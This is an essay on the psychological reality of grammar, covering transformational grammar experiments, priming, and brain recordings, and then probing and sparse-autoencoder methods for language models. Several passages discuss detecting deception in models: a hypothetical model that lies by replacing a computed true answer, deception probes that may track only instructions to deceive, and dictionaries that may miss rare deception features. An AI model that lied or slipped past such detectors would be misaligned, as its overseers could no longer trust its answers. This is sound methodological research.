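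Fortis gives another example. "It is obvious that Fred loves Mary" is easier than "That Fred loves Mary is obvious", although linguists derived the first from the second by an extra step. The step makes the grammar more economical, but it is hard to see why a speaker would construct the harder sentence first to produce the easier one.

Negatives were also a problem, because people typically took longer to confirm a true negative sentence than to reject a false one, even though the two have the same number of transformations. This is probably because people mostly use negatives to deny something that somebody might have believed. "The whale is not a fish" is a natural remark, but it takes a moment to see why anyone would say "The whale is not a bicycle." As psychologists added decision procedures to their models to account for such results, the transformations explained less and less of the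 data.

### How a new grammar changed the count

The additive pattern that Miller and McKean found also depended on how they counted the transformations. Critics pointed out that "The guard did not check my pass" contains a "did" that is missing from "The guard checked my pass". The 1957 grammar added this "did" with a separate transformation, so the negative required two transformations rather than one. On the new count, the response times no longer supported the theory.

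In 1965 Chomsky published a revised grammar in which a sentence's deep structure already contains a marker for negation and the rule that inserts "did" applies later. Researchers could then interpret the response times as measuring the complexity of deep structures instead of the number of transformations, which made the results defensible again even though nobody had repeated the experiment. Interpretations of sentence-recall studies changed in the same way, because they depended on when in a derivation the grammar inserts pronouns, and linguists disagreed about that.

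Scientists can legitimately reinterpret old data in the light of a better theory, and physicists do it too. But the linguists had revised the grammar for their own reasons, mostly to do with which sentences it allowed and how simply it described them. Psychologists had to keep adjusting their hypotheses to match, and none of their results seemed able to force a change in the grammar. In 1966 Fodor and Garrett wrote that the linguistic evidence for the structures was so strong that it was difficult to imagine an experiment overturning them. The psychologist Judith Greene warned in 1972 that linguists could accept any data that suited them as evidence about language and attribute the rest to performance.

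### Which assumption failed

Fodor, Bever and Garrett reviewed the experiments in a 1974 textbook and concluded that the derivational theory was probably false. They thought there was good evidence for the structures that the grammar assigns to sentences, but poor evidence that people carry out transformations in their heads. A listener may well work out from a passive sentence that the guard did the checking and the pass was what he checked, without converting the sentence into an active one.

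The linguists Robert Berwick and Amy Weinberg replied that the argument had more than one weak point. As Pereplyotchik sets it out, four claims could not all be true:

1. People use the correct grammar directly when they process sentences.
2. The transformational grammar of the 1960s is the correct one.
3. Active and passive sentences take the same time to process.
4. Processing time is an accurate measure of processing complexity.

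Fodor, Bever and Garrett rejected the first claim, but each of the others also had its critics. (Philosophers call the general problem the Duhem–Quine thesis, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the same Quine. An experiment tests a group of assumptions together, and a bad result doesn't identify the false one.)

In 1978 Joan Bresnan kept the idea that people use the grammar directly but proposed a different grammar, in which the mental dictionary lists the active and passive forms of a verb separately. If looking up one form is as quick as looking up the other, passives should take no longer than actives, which is what Slobin had found.

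Kenneth Forster and Ilmar Olbrei disputed the third in 1973. They presented the words of each sentence in rapid succession and found that non-reversible passives did take longer than actives. They also argued that matching sentences to pictures is a poor test of how people process sentences. People were slower to match passives even when the picture appeared three seconds after the sentence. They must have finished processing the sentence by then, so the delay probably arose when they compared it with the picture.

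Berwick and Weinberg themselves questioned the fourth claim. Suppose that finding a sentence's surface structure takes 100 milliseconds and finding its deep structure takes another 100. A listener who does one after the other needs 200 milliseconds, but one who does both at once needs only 100, so the extra work doesn't show up in the reaction time. Reaction times can therefore be evidence for or against a grammar only after someone has established how the mind schedules its work, which nobody had done.

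These replies show that the experiments did not refute transformational grammar. Colin Phillips and Shevaun Lewis, two linguists who reviewed the episode in 2013, called reports of its defeat "somewhat stylized history", and Pereplyotchik agrees. But they also remove the support the early experiments seemed to provide. If equal times are compatible with transformations because the mind might work in parallel, then a difference in times is only weak evidence for them, because the delay might have another cause. The psychologist Alan Garnham concluded in 1983 that the experiments were irrelevant to the theory's truth, since nobody could test the theory without arbitrary assumptions about the rest of the system.

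Berwick and Weinberg also tried to defend transformational grammar by suggesting that listeners might use a second, more convenient grammar, as long as a simple procedure could convert its analyses into the transformational ones. Pereplyotchik objects that only the second grammar would then do anything in the listener's head, while the transformational grammar would fit what people say without guiding it.

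### Garden paths and misplaced clicks

The evidence for structures came from other kinds of experiment. Some of these also measured time, but in a way that required fewer assumptions. In 1983 Keith Rayner and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they read one of two sentences:

- The spy saw the cop with the binoculars, but the cop didn't see him.
- The spy saw the cop with a revolver, but the cop didn't see him.

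Readers paused longer just after "revolver" in "the spy saw the cop with a revolver" than just after "binoculars" in "the spy saw the cop with binoculars". The researchers proposed that readers first attach the "with" phrase to "saw", taking it to describe how the spy saw the cop. A spy can see with binoculars but not with a revolver, so readers of the "revolver" sentence have to go back and attach the phrase to "the cop". Psycholinguists call sentences that mislead readers like this garden-path sentences. The hypothesis predicts where the delay should occur, and the two sentences are almost identical up to that point, so the total reading time for each kind of sentence matters little. A sceptic could say that readers simply expect certain words after "saw the cop with". Pereplyotchik answers that the statistics that explain such preferences are about phrases, so using them already assumes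 that readers group words into phrases.

In the click experiments that Fodor, Bever and Garrett described, people listened to recorded speech containing a short click and then said where they had heard it. They tended to place it at a boundary between constituents, even when it had come earlier or later. This looks like the evidence Quine wanted for his sentence ABC, and getting it doesn't require asking listeners which constituents are real. If a click during "checked" seems to come just before the word, listeners presumably group "The guard checked my pass" as "the guard" and "checked my pass". If the click seems to come just after the word, the groups are presumably "the guard checked" and "my pass".

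But "checked my pass" is also a unit of meaning, so someone who divided the sentence into an agent and an action without using any grammar would misplace the click in the same way. Pereplyotchik reports that many of the early studies did not control for this, and he considers later work on priming more convincing.

### Structural priming

People tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just heard or produced, which is called structural priming. For example, English speakers can say "The boy gave the girl flowers", a double-object sentence, or "The boy gave flowers to the girl", a prepositional one. In 1990 Kathryn Bock and Helga Loebell had people read sentences aloud and then describe pictures of someone giving something away. After reading sentences such as "IBM moved a bigger computer to the Sears store", people were more likely to describe the pictures with a prepositional sentence.

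The sentence about IBM doesn't describe giving. Its "to" introduces a place, not a recipient, and it shares hardly any words with the descriptions. Bock and Loebell therefore inferred that it was the grammatical structure that carried over. The linking hypothesis is that a mental representation stays active for a while after use, which makes it easier to use again. This hypothesis doesn't require counting operations or assuming the order in which they happen.

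One word, "to", does carry over, though. Jayden Ziegler and colleagues argued in 2019 that the original experiment had not controlled for shared words well enough, and that priming requires a shared construction, including its meaning, and not just a shared arrangement of phrases. But Pereplyotchik cites studies that found priming between sentences with different prepositions, and between German and English in people who speak both. Few participants in the debate doubt that people represent some kind of structure, and they now argue mostly about which kind.

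Priming can also test one proposed structure against another. Since the passive transformation moves an object to the front, "The boat was carried by five people" has "the boat" as its underlying object, and "Five people were carried by the boat" has "five people". In 1992 Bock and colleagues had people read such sentences and then describe a picture in which an alarm clock wakes a boy. "The alarm clock awakened the boy" has a lifeless subject and a living object. People used this description more often after "The boat was carried by five people", which also starts with a lifeless subject, so the surface order influenced them. If the underlying structure had carried over instead, they should have used it more often after "Five people were carried by the boat", whose underlying object is alive, like the boy.

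This result counts against deep structures in speech production, though only in this type of sentence. Phillips and Lewis add that priming can't show how detailed people's representations are, because it occurs between sentences that differ in their finer grammatical details.

### Brain rhythms

The most direct evidence comes from a 2016 study by Nai Ding and colleagues, who used magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. They played people one-syllable words at a steady four per second, with no pauses or changes of tone to mark the phrases. Every two words formed a phrase and every four a sentence. In listeners who knew the language, brain activity rose and fell four times a second, in time with the words, but also twice a second and once a second, in time with the phrases and sentences, though nothing in the sound had those two slower rhythms.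 The researchers concluded that listeners build the phrases and sentences internally, from their knowledge of grammar. Pereplyotchik calls this powerful evidence.

Stefan Frank and Jinbiao Yang offered a simpler explanation in 2018. They replaced each word with a vector based on the words that appear near it in large collections of text. These vectors contained no information about how the words group into phrases, but the sequence of vectors had rhythms similar to those in the brain recordings.

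For example, if every sentence in the stream has the pattern of "Old dogs chase cats", marking each noun as 1 and every other word as 0 gives 0101 0101 0101, which repeats every two words. Marking only the verbs as 1 gives 0010 0010 0010, which repeats every four. A brain that merely responded differently to nouns and verbs would therefore produce both the phrase rhythm and the sentence rhythm. Ding and colleagues had controlled for how predictable each word was from the ones before it, which is different from controlling for its part of speech.

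Frank and Yang showed that this recording would look much the same if listeners ignored phrases, but not that listeners do ignore them. Other sentences could separate the two explanations, such as ones whose phrases keep a steady rhythm while the kinds of word in them vary.

### A sentence's structure and the rules behind it

Pereplyotchik distinguishes two things people may mean when they call grammar psychologically real. One is a mental phrase marker, which represents the structure of the particular sentence someone is hearing and lasts for a fraction of a second. The other is a standing rule or principle, which remains in place when nobody is speaking. Evidence for a phrase marker is not automatically evidence for a rule. If a listener groups "checked my pass" together, we can't tell which rule led her to do so, because several grammars would give the same grouping.

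*Psychosyntax* defends the reality of both phrase markers and grammatical rules, but in different senses. Pereplyotchik believes that listeners explicitly represent phrase markers. For rules, he considers three possibilities. The mind might store a rule and consult it. It might embody the rule without storing a statement of it, through a common mechanism of the kind that Davies's causal systematicity requires. Or it might only conform to the rule, producing the right results in some other way. He finds no decisive reason to think that people store rules of grammar, and suspects that they embody them.

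His summary of the book, *Psychological and Computational Models of Sentence Processing*, gives the example of a listener who has just heard "Have the sick soldiers". She may be relying on two standing principles: that an auxiliary verb at the start of a sentence introduces a question, and that the next noun phrase is its subject. Together with the word "have", these lead her to expect for the moment that "the sick soldiers" will be the subject. She will have to revise that expectation if the sentence turns out to be an order, such as "Have the sick soldiers moved". Her surprise would be evidence that she had the expectation, but much weaker evidence that she has those two principles rather than, say, a memory of many similar sentences.

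Language models have a similar division between activations, which change with every text, and weights, which training fixes. Probes and sparse autoencoders find features in activations, so at best they find something like a phrase marker. A deception feature that is active during one answer may be evidence about that answer, but not yet of a standing tendency to deceive.

### Psycholinguistic tests on language models

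Researchers have used many of these tests on language models, but processing time is of little use to them. A standard model puts every token through the same layers, whether the sentence is easy or hard. Suppose an analyst thinks that a model lies by working out the true answer and then replacing it. According to the derivational theory, lies should then take longer to produce than honest answers. But the extra step would happen within a fixed number of layers, so the model would produce each token no more slowly. She could look instead at how deep in the model the final answer forms, or at how much reasoning the model writes down first, but either measure would need a new linking hypothesis, and she would have to show that it tracks the extra step.

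One substitute for time and memory is the number of mistakes. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranked seven sentence structures, including garden-path sentences, by how well people and models handled them. Larger models' rankings tended to match the human ranking more closely. People do worse on a structure than on a simpler version of it, but whether a model did too depended on its strength, presumably because weak models fail on both versions and strong ones succeed on both. Counting mistakes can't show whether a model that makes none analyses sentences as people do.

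Another substitute is the distance between activations. *Neural reality of argument structure constructions* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) used it to test a claim of construction grammar, a family of theories in which sentence patterns have meanings of their own. In "He sneezed the napkin off the table", the idea that he moved the napkin can't come from the verb, since sneezing doesn't normally move anything. Construction grammarians say it comes from the pattern.

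Li and colleagues' first test copied an experiment from 2000, in which people sorted 16 sentences into four piles by overall meaning. The sentences combined four verbs with four constructions, so "Chris threw Linda the pencil" could go either with "Pat threw the keys onto the roof", which has the same verb, or with "Beth got Liz an invitation", which has the same construction. On average, people's piles were closer to a sort by construction than to a sort by verb. To test the models, the researchers averaged the activations for each sentence's tokens and used an algorithm to group the closest sentences, using 1,000 sets of English sentences. The groups followed the verb for a model trained on one million words or word pieces, but followed the construction for models trained on ten million or more, and this tendency grew with more training. Chinese learners of English had shown a similar shift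 as they became more proficient.

The parallel is striking but incomplete. In German, people had sorted mainly by verb, while the models still grouped by construction. The result could also have a less interesting explanation. In the original sentences, every sentence like "Chris threw Linda the pencil" contains two people's names, and every sentence like "Pat threw the keys onto the roof" contains a preposition. A method that detected only names and prepositions could separate these two groups without using any information about what the constructions mean.

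The second test used nonsense sentences to study meaning. People who have just read "He daxed her the norp" recognise the word "gave" more quickly, apparently because the pattern suggests giving. Li and colleagues tested the model RoBERTa on sentences of real words in absurd combinations, such as "She traded her the epicenter", and compared the activation for "traded" with typical activations for "gave", "made", "put" and "took". For sentences with this pattern, the closest on average was "gave". For each of the other three patterns, the closest was also the verb that matched it. The match was less consistent when the comparison used rarer verbs, such as "handed" instead of "gave".

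The main weakness, which the authors acknowledge, is that an activation for a word also contains information about the words around it. About 87 per cent of uses of "give" have the pattern of "She gave him the book", so the activation for "gave" may be close to the one for "traded" because the two verbs occur in similar surroundings, not because both involve a transfer. The human experiment measured how quickly people recognised a word, whereas the model's version measures the distance between activations. Its linking hypothesis is that nearby activations have similar meanings, and the effect of surrounding words puts that hypothesis in doubt.

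*LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know* checks the sorting method. Jonathan Dunn and Mai Mohamed Eida took sets of 100 sentences that, in their judgement, all had the same construction, and asked GPT-4 to pick out examples of invented ones, such as the "Pristine Exemplar construction". It sorted the sentences with 90 to 95 per cent consistency. Much of that consistency may result from the way they counted. Each prompt contained six sentences drawn at random, so in 100 prompts most pairs of sentences would appear together at most once, and a pair that appears together only once can't be sorted inconsistently.

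They also had an algorithm divide each set in two according to another model's activations, then trained a classifier to tell the halves apart. The classifier scored between 0.94 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for real constructions. These high scores are not very surprising, because the classifier read the same activations that the algorithm had used to divide the sets. But they show that a high score is not evidence that the categories mean anything to speakers of English.

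### Priming in language models

Priming is easier to transfer from people to models, because researchers can observe the same behaviour in both. *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2023) looks for priming across languages, where repeated words are less likely to explain the effect. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024) examines which properties of words and sentences influence priming.

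In people, unusual structures prime more strongly than common ones. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, used this effect to study how language models learn from their context. A learner that adjusts in proportion to its errors should change more after a surprising sentence, and they found that models do. The result suggests that the models' adaptation resembles error-driven learning, but it doesn't show which representations change.

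Most of this work measured the probability a model assigned to a given sentence. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) had seven models write instead. Each model read a sentence in which, for example, someone gave a toy to a man, and then completed a beginning such as "The student sent the". The researchers compared these completions with those written after no sentence, an unrelated sentence such as "Roger is lucky", or a sentence with the alternative structure. All seven models used the matching structure most often after reading a sentence that had it.

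The models wrote far more prepositional sentences than double-object ones, so the size of the priming effect depends on how one measures it. If priming raised the first from 20 to 30 per cent and the second from 2 to 5 per cent (invented figures), the prepositional sentences would gain more in percentage points, but the double-object sentences would gain more relative to their starting rate. Pucci and colleagues found this pattern. Only the relative measure matches the human tendency for rarer structures to prime more strongly.

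They also found stronger priming when the second sentence continued with a person from the first, as in "The man sent the". They attribute this to coherence, but the continuation also repeats the word "man", and they acknowledge that they can't yet separate the effect of coherence from that of repetition.

The double-object results are more informative. A prepositional completion needs the word "to", which the model has just read, so the model might produce the structure just by repeating the word. Ziegler and colleagues made this objection to Bock and Loebell. A double-object sentence has no such word to copy. The double-object labels are also more reliable. Pucci and colleagues identified the structures with a classifier and checked its labels by hand for three of the models. They found that 83 to 94 per cent of the double-object labels were correct, compared with only 50 to 72 per cent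 of the prepositional labels.

Even so, priming is weaker evidence of an internal representation in a model than in a person. By the time a person describes the picture, the first sentence is over, so whatever influences her must have stayed in her head. A language model still has the whole first sentence in its input and can use it again for every word it writes. It could copy the order of nouns and verbs without representing a phrase. Pucci and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of completions were longer than the sentence that primed them, so the models were not just copying a sequence of word types from beginning to end, but they could still have copied the part that identifies the construction.

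Priming experiments can rule out explanations. If priming occurs between sentences with no words in common, repeated words don't explain it. If a supposed structure never primes anything, there is some reason to doubt that the model represents it. But a model that builds phrases and one that matches word types could write the same completions. To tell them apart, researchers need to intervene on the supposed representation without changing the words of the first sentence.

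## Controls that separate the model from the text and the method

A language model can copy a sentence pattern from its prompt without representing the pattern's structure, because the pattern is already in the text. Similarly, the philosopher Michael Devitt thinks a grammar can be true of the sentences people produce even if none of its rules are in their heads.

### Horseshoes, chess and bees

*Linguistics is not Psychology* (Devitt, 2003) starts from the difference between a skill and its products. Nobody would expect a theory of horseshoes, which describes their iron, shape and nail holes, to be the same as a theory of the blacksmith's skill, which describes some state of his mind or body.

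The difference is easier to miss when the products follow rules. In chess, a bishop moves only diagonally, and a move that breaks this rule isn't a chess move. A good player makes only legal moves, but she may never think that this piece is a bishop and must therefore move diagonally. Devitt calls the rules that define the products structure rules, and the rules by which someone produces them processing rules. He also imagines a machine that proves theorems in formal logic. Structure rules determine which strings of symbols count as formulas, and everything the machine prints obeys them, but it works by rules of inference, which turn some formulas into others.

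Devitt's favourite example is the honeybee, which returns from a distant food source and dances on the honeycomb. The biologist Karl von Frisch worked out the dance's code, in which the angle between the bee's waggling run and the vertical equals the angle between the directions of the food and the sun. Devitt (2013) points out in *The "Linguistic Conception" of Grammars* that von Frisch explained what the dance means, but that nobody has yet explained how bees produce it. We know only that something in the bee "respects" the code, meaning that it tends to produce dances that follow the code.

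Devitt thinks that a grammar of English is like von Frisch's code. If the grammar is correct, something in each speaker respects its rules, but the rules themselves may not be in the speaker. Chomsky, as Devitt reads him, argues that the rules of grammars are real parts of the mind because grammars are well supported and we should take well-supported theories to describe something real. Devitt accepts that the rules are real, but thinks they may belong to the language instead. Placing them in the mind requires a further psychological assumption, which needs its own evidence. Quine had asked which of two equivalent grammars speakers have, but Devitt's doubt would remain even if English had only one correct grammar.

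Smith (2006), in *Why We Still Need Knowledge of Language*, replies that sentences differ from horseshoes because someone who knows nothing about smithing can measure a horseshoe, but someone who knows no Russian can't tell a Russian sentence from noises that merely sound Russian. A sentence's structure isn't in its sound either. In "John seemed to think Peter promised to leave", linguists posit a silent subject of "leave" that refers to Peter, and no recording contains it. Smith concludes that sounds have syntactic properties only through their relation to speakers' minds, so nobody can study sentences separately from what speakers know.

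Devitt agrees that syntax depends on speakers and their conventions, but notes that economic facts ultimately depend on physical facts without making economics a branch of physics. Smith finds this beside the point, because for Chomsky linguistic symbols are mental representations rather than things that merely depend on them. Collins (2007), in *Review of Ignorance of Language*, doubts that current grammatical theory is as free of psychological commitments as Devitt supposes. Longworth, in *Ignorance of Linguistics*, wonders whether the two sides disagree as much as they think.

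Smith may well be right that sentences have structure only for minds, but this wouldn't settle which rules those minds use. He accepts that speakers don't represent the rules in the form linguists give them.

### Three possible sources of a feature

Devitt's point is stronger for language models, because people wrote the text that goes into them. A contract contains legal terms and a swindler's letter contains lies, whatever a model does with them. Smith's reply doesn't help here, because if text has structure only in relation to minds, the minds of its writers and readers are enough to give it that structure. Showing that a model also represents the structure requires separate evidence.

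A feature that an analyst finds in a model's activations may come from the model's processing, from the text, or from her method. A probe could detect legal terms in the activations even if the model passed its input along unchanged, and a very flexible probe can find a pattern in almost anything. To tell these sources apart, the analyst needs controls, which are comparisons in which the supposed feature cannot be present. Any score her method still gets in such a comparison must come from another source.

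### Control tasks and selectivity

Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes a control that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019 to check whether a probe learns a task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. Suppose an analyst trains a probe to tell nouns from verbs. For the control task, she tosses a coin to give each word in the vocabulary a 1 or a 0, and the word keeps that label in every sentence. Because the labels are random, the model cannot have learned them, so a probe can predict them only by memorising the label for each word.

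Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Here are some invented results for two probes:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| Flexible | 97% | 93% | 4 points |

The flexible probe is more accurate, but it could have scored almost as well by memorising words, so its 97 per cent is weak evidence that the activations distinguish nouns from verbs. The linear probe also memorises a little, since it scores above the 50 per cent that guessing would give on the random labels, but memorising can't easily explain its 95 per cent.

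Random labels can reveal that a method is able to learn arbitrary labels by itself, but not that it relies on a misleading property of the text. A probe that detects instructions to deceive, rather than deception itself, can do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity will be high.

### The information that was already in the text

In 2020 Tiago Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic objection to probing. Let s be a sentence, h the activation that the model computes from it, and T some property, such as whether the subject is plural. Then

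I(T; h) ≤ I(T; s)

Mutual information, written I, is the average amount that one thing reveals about another, measured in bits. If half the sentences in a sample have plural subjects, finding out whether a sentence's subject is plural gives one bit of information. The sentence determines the answer, so it contains the whole bit. The model computes the activation from the sentence alone, so the activation can contain at most one bit. If the model gives every sentence a different activation, the activation contains exactly one bit, even if the model's weights are random.

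An analyst who asks how much information the activations contain about plurals is asking about the text. Even a probe with unlimited power would find no more of this information than the text contains.

The objection is correct, but it relies on a very broad definition of information, which ignores how hard the information is to extract. Under that definition, an encrypted letter contains as much information as the original, although hardly anyone can read it. Likewise, the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" contains the information that it is true, because a reader who knew every fact could tell. A model's later layers can do only a limited amount of computation, so it matters whether a property is easy to read from the activations. If one weighted sum of the activations reveals that the subject is plural, the next layer can use that information immediately.

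Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Millière reports that some prefer linear probes because they are less able to reconstruct a property that the model hasn't made explicit. Others argue that complex probes, with proper controls, better estimate all the information present. The two sides could both be right, since they are measuring different things. For the claim that a feature is part of how a model works, how easily a probe can read the feature is more relevant, and it is natural to compare the probe's performance with that of the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained model.

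### Separating grammar from probability

Two papers from 2026 illustrate current practice. Both use simple probes to study grammaticality, and one still compares them with probes trained on shuffled labels. But the papers focus mostly on ruling out other properties the probes might be detecting, mainly probability, and on testing the probes on sentences unlike those they were trained on.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between grammaticality and probability with two sentences. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make this error. The other sentence, about a key too rusty to go into its keyhole, is grammatical, but hardly anyone will ever need to say it. The linguist Roni Katzir has argued that language models lack this distinction because they learn only to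 predict likely text. If he is right, a probe meant to detect grammaticality will actually measure probability.

Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from ordinary text and damaged each one by inserting up to five random tokens, deleting up to five, or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They had a language model check 5,000 of the pairs, and it classified about 94 per cent of the damaged sentences as ungrammatical. They trained linear probes on last-token activations from six models, with one to nine billion parameters, to distinguish original from damaged sentences. Then they tested the probes on collections of sentences made for studying grammar, which contain subtler errors.

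On these collections, the probes separated good sentences from bad ones better than the models' own probabilities did. Probability did better than the probes on pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", where both sentences are grammatical but one is implausible. If the probes had simply measured probability, they should have done about as well as probability on both kinds of test. Probe scores and probabilities also ranked sentences quite differently, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.47, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Probes trained only on English generally matched or beat probability in six other languages, which makes it less likely that they had learned some quirk of English vocabulary.

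Wang and colleagues could also predict a sentence's average probability per token moderately well from the same kind of activation. So their finding is that grammaticality and probability can be decoded separately, not that the models track one instead of the other. A fairly good probe needed only about ten well-chosen numbers from all those in a model's layers. Probes on randomly chosen numbers also did better than chance, but worse than probes on the well-chosen ones, especially when the probes used very few numbers. The signal therefore seems to be spread widely but unevenly, rather than confined to a few grammar neurons.

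Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged the activations of the grammatical sentences and those of the ungrammatical ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

After centring the activations on zero, they classed a sentence as grammatical if θ·x was positive, where x is the sentence's activation. This probe has no weights to adjust, so it can memorise very little. They still compared it with probes fitted to shuffled labels, and counted a probe as successful only if it was significantly better than those and at least five percentage points more accurate.

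They chose five points with the help of a second control. In "These dogs likes to jump", the error appears at "likes". The models process text from left to right, so the activation for "dogs" can't contain information about the error. Probes fitted at that earlier position scored between 2.62 points below and 1.65 points above the shuffled-label level, which shows how much a score can vary when there is nothing to detect.

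To separate grammaticality from probability, Li and Kim fitted probes to grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of those available and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would learn to treat improbable sentences as grammatical and do no better than chance on ordinary sentences. But average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any of the 25 models. Plausibility also had little effect. Probes fitted to plausible sentences were, on average, about one point less accurate on implausible ones.

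Some overlap with other properties remained. Probes for grammaticality succeeded on about 11 per cent of the data sets about properties such as truth, plausibility and vividness, compared with 56 per cent of the data sets about other points of grammar. Li and Kim therefore removed from θ the component it shared with those other properties, and the probes worked about as well as before. When they removed the component it shared with other grammaticality probes, the probes stopped working, which shows that the procedure can destroy a signal when it removes the right component.

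Together the two papers make a good case that grammaticality can be decoded separately from the probability of the whole sentence. They are less successful at ruling out the possibility that the probes detect surprise at a single word. An error like "dogs likes" makes one word very unexpected but may hardly change the average for a long sentence. A probe that detected one such word anywhere in the sentence would pass most of these tests, because the controls for probability used whole sentences. The signal is also fairly weak in Li and Kim's version. In their five best models, successful probes for English were right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

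The most useful evidence on whether a feature comes from the text or the model is the difference between models. Li and Kim fitted probes to examples from the linguistics literature. The probes succeeded on 13 per cent of 67 test sets in the smallest model and 94 per cent in the largest. The sentences were the same, so the difference must come from the models, though larger models also have longer activations, which may help a probe succeed. Li and Kim leave to future work whether a model uses the distinction when it writes.

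### Dictionaries for untrained models

Sparse autoencoders have no labels to shuffle, so they need a different control. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained them on transformers with random weights. These models had learned nothing about language, but the autoencoders still found interpretable features in them. Korznikov and colleagues list this result among the known limitations of the method.

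This result can arise because even a random model starts from the same vector every time a token appears, and its layers scramble these vectors in the same way each time. If legal texts often use "plaintiff" and "hereby", their activations will have something in common, and a dictionary may assign a direction to it. An analyst who read the texts that activate this direction could label it "legal language" and be right about the texts. This is a pure case of Devitt's possibility, since the pattern exists in the texts and the model contributes only a consistent way of encoding it.

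This doesn't show that every dictionary feature of a trained model comes from the text in this way. Training might produce features that no random model has, especially ones that depend on meaning rather than particular words. But interpretability alone doesn't show that a feature is of this kind.

### A test with 3,200 known features

Nobody has a list of a real model's features to check a dictionary against, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them in varying amounts. Then they trained four current designs of sparse autoencoder on these activations. They gave every dictionary the right size, 3,200 directions, and the right number of active features, 20, neither of which an analyst of a real model would know.

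They measured reconstruction by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces. To measure recovery, they found the dictionary direction closest to each true feature by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

In one version of the test, all the features were equally common. Three of the designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, explained about 67 per cent of the variance. But BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200 true features with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the true features. TopK allows each activation exactly the same number of active features, and the researchers think this strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

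In the other version, some features were much more common than others, as researchers believe they are in real models. The most common appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, or fewer than 300 of the 3,200. The features they found were almost all among the most common.

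A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its features are wrong. The test also suggests that rare features are the easiest to miss, and these could include features for deception in a model that seldom deceives. The test's main weakness is that its artificial features occurred independently, whereas real ones presumably don't. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make the task harder, and TopK again did best on a more structured artificial data set.

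### Partly random dictionaries

The experiments on real activations compared trained dictionaries with partly random ones. One control kept the decoder's directions at their random starting values. Another did the same with the encoder's weights, which determine when each feature is active. A third, the "soft-frozen" control, let the decoder's directions move only if their similarity to their starting values stayed at 0.8 or more.

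Besides reconstruction, they used three common tests of whether features are meaningful:

- **Interpretability.** GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a description. A second copy uses the description to predict which of 100 other texts activate the feature.
- **Sparse probing.** The researchers pick the single feature that best separates two categories, such as positive and negative reviews, and measure how well it classifies new texts.
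- **Causal editing.** They replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", to see whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French.

These are the scores for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Test | Trained dictionary | Best partly random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
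| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random dictionaries even had features with descriptions like "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". The sparse probing scores are perhaps the easiest to explain, because the test picks the best match from a dictionary of 73,728 features, and some of those will match almost any category by chance.

The table makes the controls look somewhat better than they are, because no single control got all of these scores. The 0.69 for probing came from the dictionary with a fully random decoder, which scored only about 0.55 on editing. The 0.73 for editing came from the soft-frozen dictionary, which scored 0.66 on probing. Korznikov and colleagues also repeated the comparison in another layer and another model, with three training runs each. The trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and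 20 of 30 on editing, though usually not by much.

It is also debatable how random the soft-frozen dictionary is. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In activations of 2,304 numbers, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves room for a lot of learning. Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the similarity to a learned direction could still reach 0.31.

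The other controls also learn something. If the decoder is random, the encoder can still learn to activate a feature whenever a text mentions kindness. The feature's label would then describe the texts accurately, but its decoder direction would be arbitrary, so an analyst who steered the model along it would have no reason to expect kinder answers.

### Checking the benchmarks

If random parts hardly lower a dictionary's score, the tests may be flawed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection. It measured how much the scores varied when the tests were repeated on the same dictionary, tracked the scores of several dictionaries during training, and compared the scores of 35 dictionaries with their true quality on artificial activations.

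Two of the tests failed badly. Both remove the features most closely associated with a category and measure the effect on probes. On Spurious Correlation Removal, a perfect dictionary containing the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test removed many features at once, better dictionaries tended to get worse scores. Scores on Targeted Probe Perturbation had almost no relation to true quality at the test's usual setting, and at larger settings they fell as training went on. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

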